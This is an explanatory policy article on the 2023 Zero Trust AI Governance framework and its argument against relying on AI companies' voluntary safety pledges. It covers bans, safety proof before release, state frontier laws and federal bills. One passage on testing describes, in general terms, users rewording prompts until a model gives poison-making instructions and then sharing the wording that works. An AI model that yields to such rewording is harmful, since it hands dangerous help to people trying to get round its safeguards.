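# Zero Trust AI Governance: the case against relying on AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

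## The 2023 pledges and the framework written in reply

"Zero Trust AI Governance" is a short policy framework that three American advocacy groups published in August 2023. The groups (Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC) want governments to stop relying on self-regulation, in which AI companies write the rules for their own conduct and judge whether they have followed them. Instead, they want governments to enforce existing law, ban some practices outright, and require companies to show that a system is not harmful before releasing it.

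On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. These were public promises about their own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Zero Trust AI Governance, which argues against relying on such promises, came out less than three weeks later.

### What the companies promised

The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In plain words, the companies promised to:

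1. Test major new models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Outside experts would take part, and the tests would look at weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias.
2. Share information with governments and with each other about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who has them can run it.
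4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar markers so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its safety tests and its effects on fairness.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced systems that help with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

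Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. It is fairly simple to check whether a company runs a reward scheme for reported flaws, but it is hard to say what would break the seventh commitment's general promise to empower "trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no usable test of compliance in the text, so to assess the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

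The pledges also had gaps. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the watermarking promise left out text. More seriously, they found nothing explicit on how the results of red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. Read literally, the first commitment allowed a company to run every promised test, find a serious problem and release the model anyway. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight without any detail on who would do the auditing.

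In the July text, the White House called the pledges "only a first step" and said that the risks would require new laws and enforcement. The companies said they intended the promises to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The pledges are therefore a stopgap, but they have no end date if such regulations never arrive. Microsoft went further the same day and said it would support a licensing regime for highly capable models.

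The two sides were closer than the framework's title suggests. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald noted that EPIC and the administration agreed that voluntary commitments were inadequate. The remaining dispute was over whether such commitments would prepare the way for law or replace it, a question Ee and O'Brien left open.

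### Later signatories and a change of scope

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Apple joined on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the pledges more warmly, as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

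Between the first and second rounds, the White House rewrote the clause defining which models the promises covered. In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The clause listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to surpass. The model-specific promises therefore covered nothing that the public was using in the summer of 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) read them as applying only to the next generation.

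Under the July clause, a company well behind the leaders could have released five models in a row, each better than its last but all weaker than GPT-4, without having to red-team or publicly report on any of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with the signing company's own most advanced model, so it would have covered all five. Neither version covers a model weaker than its maker's best, however many people use it.

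The September text was also softer in places. Companies now had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their testing had to be consistent with their contractual obligations. Some of this is reasonable, since a firm that makes image-editing software has little reason to test whether its model can help with radiological weapons, but it leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

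### The three groups and their timing

Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of large technology companies through legislation, regulation and direct advocacy. The AI Now Institute is a research group that works on AI policy. EPIC defends privacy and open government and runs a project on AI and human rights.

*Zero Trust AI Governance* was published on 10 August 2023, the day before the hacker convention DEF CON 31 opened a public red-teaming event in Las Vegas. The White House had backed the event in May, when its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would submit their systems to public evaluation there. According to the organisers' statement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people attended and tested language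 models from eight companies.

This was a good moment for the three groups to object. Hackers would be probing the models in public only because the companies had agreed to it, just as they had agreed to the July pledges. In the press release for the framework, Accountable Tech (2023) accused the large companies of "jockeying to secure a new era of self-regulation" and offered the framework as a remedy. Accountable Tech's co-founder Jesse Lehrich told The Verge, in *AI companies must prove their AI is safe, says nonprofit group* (2023), that the technology was evolving faster than new laws could, and that members of Congress would soon be away campaigning. The groups sent the framework to politicians and agencies that were drafting rules.

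The framework never mentions the July pledges by name, referring only to "a range of voluntary steps" by industry leaders. The connection is plainer in the press release, where Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, called voluntary commitments "no substitute for enforceable regulation". The trade publication PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* treated the framework as an answer to the White House deal. CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public* described it more broadly, as a response to all the proposals from companies, Congress and the White House. The broader reading fits better, because the groups also reject regulation that relies mainly on audits, which no one had promised in any detail in July.

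### What "zero trust" means

The framework's title comes from computer security. In an older style of network, a user who had logged in could move around inside fairly freely. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) explains that a zero trust network constantly authenticates and verifies every user, with no user trusted by default. The framework applies this idea to policy, with companies in place of the users and the government doing the checking. Ben Winters of EPIC, one of the framework's writers, told CyberScoop that the aim was to "flip the premise that companies can and should be trusted to regulate themselves".

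The analogy is useful but limited, because software can check a password thousands of times a second, whereas checking an AI company takes skilled staff, access to the system and some agreement on what to measure. Narayanan and colleagues note that proposals like this one assume, among other things, government talent and a working industry of outside auditors.

The pledges and the framework also cover different things. The strongest July promises concerned unreleased models. The three groups were at least as worried about systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants, and they count algorithmic decision-making as AI alongside chatbots and the models underneath them. Narayanan and colleagues compared five governance proposals and found that the framework was the only one not aimed chiefly at frontier systems. A company could keep every promise it made to the White House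 and still do little about the harms that the three groups prioritized.

### The first principle: enforce existing law

Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) sets out three principles in this order:

1. "Time is of the essence – start by vigorously enforcing existing laws."
2. Lawmakers should adopt bright-line rules, which forbid or require a plainly described act so that anyone can see a breach without weighing costs and benefits.
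3. Companies should carry the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, and show at each phase of a system's life that it is not harmful.

The first principle is based on the concern that passing a new statute takes years and creating a new agency takes longer, while the harms are already happening. The groups suspect that some executives called for a new AI agency partly because creating one would take so long. Federal officials had already said that existing laws apply to AI. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission jointly promised to use their enforcement powers on automated systems. The framework asks them to keep that promise in four areas of law.

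**Discrimination.** The groups name seven statutes, including the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It is already unlawful for a landlord to turn away tenants because of their race, and equally unlawful to buy software that does it, so no new offence is needed.

The FTC has a broad consumer protection mandate and was already warning companies about AI-driven scams and exaggerated claims for AI products. The groups especially favored ordering companies to delete algorithms trained on data they had obtained unlawfully. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but deletion takes away what it broke the law to build. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute's version of the framework with links to its sources, cites the FTC's 2022 action against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers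 over sensitive data collected from children.

**Competition.** The groups complained that the largest firms were using familiar anticompetitive methods to win the AI market, including tying (making customers take one product in order to get another), exclusive deals, restrictive licences and buying companies for their data. They asked the FTC and the Justice Department to use all the authority they had, and to strengthen it through two projects then under way, a revision of the merger guidelines and an FTC rulemaking on commercial surveillance.

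**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most civil suits over content that other people post. If a diner publishes a false and damaging review, the restaurant can sue the diner but generally not the website. The groups argue that the shield should not protect generative AI, and they note that the lawmakers who wrote it agree. Their argument depends on who is speaking. Lehrich, speaking to The Verge, contrasted an angry customer's Yelp review with "GPT making up defamatory things", which has no human author outside the company.

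The law on this was unsettled in 2023, with few precedents for suing the maker of a chatbot over a false statement. Nover, in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, thought Section 230 probably did not protect services like ChatGPT. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) credited the law with the growth of platforms such as Facebook and Yelp, and asked whether AI services enjoy the same protection. Another worry is that small companies can less easily afford to be sued. The groups' request was fairly modest. They asked policymakers to file briefs in the cases that would settle the question, including defamation suits over ChatGPT's output, and to support plaintiffs seeking redress.

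Enforcing existing law needs no vote in Congress, but it mostly works after someone has been hurt, and it depends on agencies that the groups' own third principle describes as under-resourced. The groups call enforcement a first step, and it seems to be no more than that.

### Reception

Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, raised the objection behind the framework before the framework was published. When the White House announced the July pledges, she said, "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough." In fuller remarks, which the AI Now Institute republished, she criticized the choice of subjects. She said the list covered problems that were "comfortable to business as usual" and left out competition. On privacy and bias, she said, the companies had offered more research, when a great deal already existed and accountability was missing.

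Press coverage in August was mostly descriptive. The Verge and CyberScoop both led with the refusal to trust companies and reported that the groups were not calling for a single new regulator. Lehrich conceded to The Verge that smaller firms might balk at so much regulation, but thought lawmakers could tailor the requirements to a company's size. Pitt Cyber, the University of Pittsburgh's cyber institute, recommended the framework in *What We're Reading*, saying it "holds nothing back".

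In November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, former president Barack Obama included the framework in a published list of what he had been reading on the subject. EPIC (2023) announced its inclusion. Obama had described the list as offering "a range of viewpoints", so he was recommending that people read the framework without endorsing its demands.

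## How bans and proof of safety before release would work

The three groups wanted governments to prevent harm as well as punish it. Their second and third principles would ban some uses of AI and require companies to produce evidence of safety before release.

### Five banned practices

The second principle calls for bright-line rules. In the AI Now Institute's edition of the framework, the rules start with five practices that the groups consider incompatible with human rights:

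- emotion recognition, meaning software that infers a person's psychological state from biometric data such as the face or voice
- predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public spaces
- social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour and treats them better or worse as a result
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers, including independent contractors.

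The groups prefer flat bans because they think audits give companies too much control. An audit needs an agreed standard, access to the system and a skilled examiner, and a company can influence all three. The groups are most suspicious of audits by a company's own staff or by contractors it pays. They argue that such audit regimes may appear strong but tend to strengthen the largest firms, overburden small ones and weaken regulators.

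Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants' enthusiasm from a video. Under an audit rule, a regulator would have to ask whether the scores are accurate, whether they are equally accurate for everyone and how much error is tolerable. The employer's experts could dispute each answer for years. If the software were banned, the regulator would only have to show that the employer uses it.

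A bright-line rule prohibits some harmless uses and misses some harmful ones. A ban on reading emotions from faces could cover a device that helps an autistic person follow a conversation. A ban on *fully* automated firing would not stop a manager from approving 400 dismissals in an afternoon without reading them.

### How the European Union's bans compare

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, bans four of the five practices that Zero Trust AI Governance would ban, but each ban is narrower. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

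| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education | Medical and safety uses; shops, advertising and most other settings |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts about places; tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime |
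| Remote biometric identification | Live identification by police in public spaces | Live searches for certain victims, imminent threats and suspects in listed serious crimes; searches of recorded footage; uses outside policing |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Scores that stay in their original context and have proportionate effects |
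| Fully automated hiring, firing and management | Nothing | The Act treats AI for hiring and managing workers as high-risk and requires human oversight, and EU data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions |

The difference is large for policing. The groups would forbid software that sends patrols to particular streets, but a European city can still use it. Article 5 goes further than their list in other areas, such as banning the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

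The European text also suggests that bright-line rules are hard to keep clear-cut. Deciding whether someone's treatment is "disproportionate" requires the kind of weighing that such rules are meant to avoid. The European Commission published well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain the article.

### Limits on data and on cloud providers

The groups also wanted to restrict the data AI companies can collect and reuse. Their rules would prohibit most secondary uses of personal data and most disclosure to third parties. A company could collect sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person had requested. The groups would ban biometric data collection in education, workplaces, housing and hiring, as well as all surveillance advertising. They saw these restrictions as competition policy as well as privacy policy, because they thought the largest firms were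 dominant mainly because of their data.

The groups' most drastic proposal would prohibit dominant cloud providers, which rent out the computing power companies use to train and run large models, from owning or having a beneficial interest in large-scale commercial AI products. The groups said Amazon, Google and Microsoft had captured the cloud market. Read literally, the rule would make Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, and Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

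The groups argued that a firm that owns both the infrastructure and the product has a reason to release the product before it is ready. They pointed to earlier American laws that separated railroads, banks and telephone companies from businesses that depended on them. But cloud companies have paid for much of the computing behind frontier models, and the groups did not explain who would replace that money.

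Two smaller rules would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own AI products and from using business customers' private data to compete unfairly with those customers. Terms such as "unfairly" and "strictly necessary" are open to argument, so parts of the second principle are less clear-cut than the bright-line rules named in its title.

### Deceptive uses of generative AI

The third principle includes three more bans, which cover spreading deepfake sexual images without consent, deliberately deceiving people to stop them voting, and impersonating someone to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud others.

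Congress has gone furthest on sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Senate passed another bill in January 2026 that would let victims sue, but it had not become law as of August.

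The tracker listed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act as only introduced. The bill covers deceptive media about federal candidates, so it would not apply to every lie about where or when to vote. Existing fraud laws cover much impersonation for gain, with or without AI.

### What a company would have to show

The third principle puts the burden of proof on companies. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that when the people harmed have to make the case instead, they often need a public platform to win redress.

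The groups' model was the approval of new drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which works roughly like this:

1. A company screens thousands of compounds, tests a few on animals and documents their composition and safety.
2. It asks the FDA for permission to test a drug on people.
3. It runs three phases of clinical trials.
4. It applies to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use.
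5. After approval, the company must label the drug properly, disclose side effects and monitor its use. Significant changes need a further application.

About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so a company pays for the evidence on a drug knowing that it will probably never be able to sell it.

For AI, the tests would depend on the product. The vendor of a system that screens job applicants would have to document how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms and how it proposed to reduce them. It would also have to show that the system complies with the law and works as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests, an inspection or changes before approving the system, and a public version of the paperwork would go into a federal database. The groups proposed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as the minimum standard for every system. The Blueprint is a White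 House document whose five protections include safety, privacy and access to a human alternative.

After release, the vendor would undergo annual civil rights and privacy assessments by independent auditors with full access to the system and its data. It would also have to run a complaints process, report serious risks quickly and tell people when they are dealing with AI. The groups want audits, but not as the main safeguard.

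They added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", since AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. A year later, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined the comparison in detail but took no position on whether to create an agency. It found that the FDA's strength comes from controlling what enters the market, and that the agency is much weaker once a drug is on sale.

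The 2024 report also narrowed the original demand. It said that FDA-style review suits finished applications best. For base models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, it described "potentially intractable challenges" because no one can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, might be a better guide for base models, and that developers should at least have to document these models and their training data.

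### What three million clean trials would show

A simple calculation shows how demanding proof can be. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would get through it at most 5% of the time:

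(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* when *p* is small.

Running *n* trials without a failure puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Showing a rate under one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Even with a failure rate under one in a million, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail up to 100 times a day.

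A company can easily run three million prompts by machine, but judging the answers is harder. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic grader that missed half of all failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate to two in a million.

The larger problem is that the trials have to resemble real use, but people bring a general-purpose model questions that no tester thought of. Tests also overlap. Three million rewordings of 3,000 questions may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, which would only put an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the rate.

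The assumption fails completely with adversarial users because they don't choose their prompts at random. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison will try one wording after another and may post online the one that works. A failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary conversations can then occur nearly every time someone pastes that prompt.

A narrow product is much easier to test. The vendor of a hiring tool can run it on a sample of real applications and compare rejection rates across groups. Drug trials, however, can still miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the trial shows only that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, which is one reason monitoring continues after approval.

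### Objections to approval before release

Taken literally, the third principle would ban general-purpose models if no company can prove them harmless. The groups' detailed proposals are milder, covering "reasonably foreseeable" harms and mitigation where possible, and the FDA itself approves drugs that injure some patients if the benefits are greater. The standard would therefore be acceptable risk. A regulator would have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but the 2024 report concedes that clear evidence of AI's specific benefits is also lacking.

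Another objection is that approval favours large firms. A $5 million testing programme is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, call an "FDA for algorithms" part of a recipe for "technological stagnation". Delay also harms people, such as patients who cannot benefit from a diagnostic tool while it waits for review.

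The AI Now Institute accepts part of this, describing the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. To address this, the groups would combine approval with the limits on cloud providers and data, and fit the tests to the product. That seems to depend on Congress passing most of the package, since approval on its own could well leave the largest companies better off.

Critics also doubt that regulators know enough to judge these systems. The FDA's history supports the groups' case. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the 2024 report, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until the agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, requiring companies to produce evidence creates much of the expertise, though it may do so slowly. The FDA also has problems with independence, since industry fees help pay for its reviews and staff move between the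 agency and the companies.

### What three states now require

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models. All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
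| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The New York and California laws rely on safety frameworks, documents in which companies publish which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. New York's law requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" one, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. California penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks.

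This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test whether a model can help make biological weapons, and that senior managers will then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer would break the law by skipping the test, but if it ran the test, found a serious risk and released the model with its managers' approval, it would have followed its framework. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in this group.

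Illinois's law goes furthest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as adding independent verification to the disclosure that earlier laws required. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The three groups might object that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the safety framework requirement for large developers does not take effect until 2028. Incident reporting starts earlier, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

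Legislators in two of these states had tried to pass stricter laws. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the legislative analysis *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

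A serious argument for requiring only disclosure is that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends on this basis that lawmakers begin with mandatory disclosure. In 2023, Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech had called it a "fiction" that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate. Neither argument shows which prescriptive rules would still make sense after two years of technical change.

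### Federal review before release

Congress has not passed a general requirement for review before release, but the executive branch has started to control some releases. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

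Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had still not published its testing framework. The 2023 proposal, by contrast, would have let the public read the documentation behind every approval.

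Senators discussed a statutory version that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they might let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

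On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), so the bill failed without a vote on its merits. Warner's separate bill, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill would not require government approval or force a developer to fix anything.

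Three stronger proposals were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to test it.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
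- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also let the government block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the third principle, though all three bills focus on advanced models. The groups also wanted regulators to check ordinary hiring tools before release, but the bills probably wouldn't require vendors of those tools to prove anything.

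## Why pledges might fail, and the case for keeping them

The three groups' case against voluntary commitments rests on how many roles a pledge leaves to the company that makes it. The case does not depend on AI executives being dishonest.

### The argument from incentives

Set out as steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The company writes the promise, so it can leave out whatever would cost it most.
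2. The company interprets the promise when a hard case comes up.
3. The company judges whether it has complied, often using evidence that no outsider can see.
4. The company pays for keeping the promise, in delays and lost sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose a lab has promised to test every "major" new model for help with biological weapons. The tests take three weeks, and a rival will launch a competing product in one week. The lab can decide that its new model is a minor update and skip the tests. It can then say it kept its promise, and nobody outside the lab has the authority to overrule it.

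Linda Griffin (2023) made the same complaint for the software maker Mozilla in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, describing a promise without penalties or a watchdog as a "handshake agreement". A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the leading labs' safety policies serious efforts, but pointed out that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how transparent to be.

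The groups also accuse the industry of hypocrisy, writing in the Accountable Tech text that its leaders call for regulation in public while "privately lobbying against meaningful accountability measures". Some evidence supports this. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency. In June, Time magazine published documents in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

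However, a company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, and some of OpenAI's later lobbying was public. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. By September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, the bill without binding federal safety standards.

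The groups think laws that rely on company-run or company-paid audits can fail in the same way as pledges, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this concern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Private auditors can therefore be useful, but it matters a great deal who picks and pays them.

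### An illustration with two labs

The numbers in this example are invented. Two competing labs have each pledged to spend three months testing every new model before release, and each now decides privately whether to keep its pledge.

| | Lab B keeps the pledge | Lab B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the pledge | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| Lab A breaks the pledge | A gets 5, B gets 1 | 2 each |

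If B keeps the pledge, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the pledge, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both labs break the pledge and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it.

Suppose a lab that breaks its pledge pays a fine *F* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. The expected penalty is *pF*. If this exceeds 2, a lab does better by keeping its pledge whatever its rival does. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 is not enough, because a lab would still gain by breaking its pledge when its rival kept its own.

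If only one breach in ten is discovered, the fine has to exceed 20 units to deter breaches, or $2 billion at $100 million per unit. The new state laws mostly cap fines for a first violation at $1 million.

A pledge could also hold without any fine if each lab made its promise conditional on the other's verified compliance. Each would say, in effect, "I will test for three months for as long as an inspector confirms that you are doing so." If the inspector catches a breach early enough, the rival stops testing too and both get 2. Let *q* be the probability of catching a breach in time. A lab that cheats on a compliant rival can then expect

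2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*.

A lab that keeps the pledge gets 3, so keeping it is the better choice whenever *q* is above two-thirds. Signing is also fairly safe, since a lab can carry on as before if its rival refuses to sign. But the inspector has to be good and quick, and a third lab that never signed could make the arrangement fail.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

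In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier labs, with offices, badges and company laptops. That would be one way to raise *q*. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would follow (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

Amodei also wanted the government to waive antitrust rules so the labs could coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Competition law is an obstacle to such coordination because an agreement between rivals to release products more slowly can look like a cartel.

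The illustration leaves out several reasons for keeping a promise. Customers and staff may prefer a careful lab, and a lab that skips its tests may suffer the accident itself. Some pledges, such as paying outsiders who report flaws, cost so little that a company has hardly any reason to break them, so the argument from incentives applies mainly to expensive promises.

### Pledges as a stopgap

Many supporters of the 2023 White House pledges saw them as a stopgap until Congress acted. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the pledges and hoped they would set the stage for binding measures. But its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* later carried the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient".

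But the stopgap has lasted more than three years, and Congress has still passed no general law on frontier models. Defenders can say that there would have been even less oversight without the pledges, and critics can say that the pledges gave Congress an excuse to wait, but both claims are hard to test.

Morar and Trivedi (2023) took a middle position in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent, but wanted deadlines, independent audits, agreed consequences for failure and a role for civil society. They also wanted legislation, and warned that toothless self-regulation might provoke Congress into passing a bad law.

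### Speed and experiment

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, welcomed the pledges because companies and officials can create and refine them much faster than laws (ITIF 2023). Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in the Washington Examiner that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understood its benefits.

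A company can improve a voluntary pledge quickly, but it can weaken one just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risks below a stated level.

A standards body with legal backing might keep much of the speed of voluntary pledges. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private American body, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared role in setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting only if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

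Another defence is that companies can try out practices before legislators adopt them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, developed this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a model's ability. For example, a developer might promise that if its model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, it will have strong protection against misuse and theft, and will delay the model if that protection is not ready. Such a promise places relatively little burden on a company until a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky expected early versions to be rough, and thought regulators could later draw on whatever worked.

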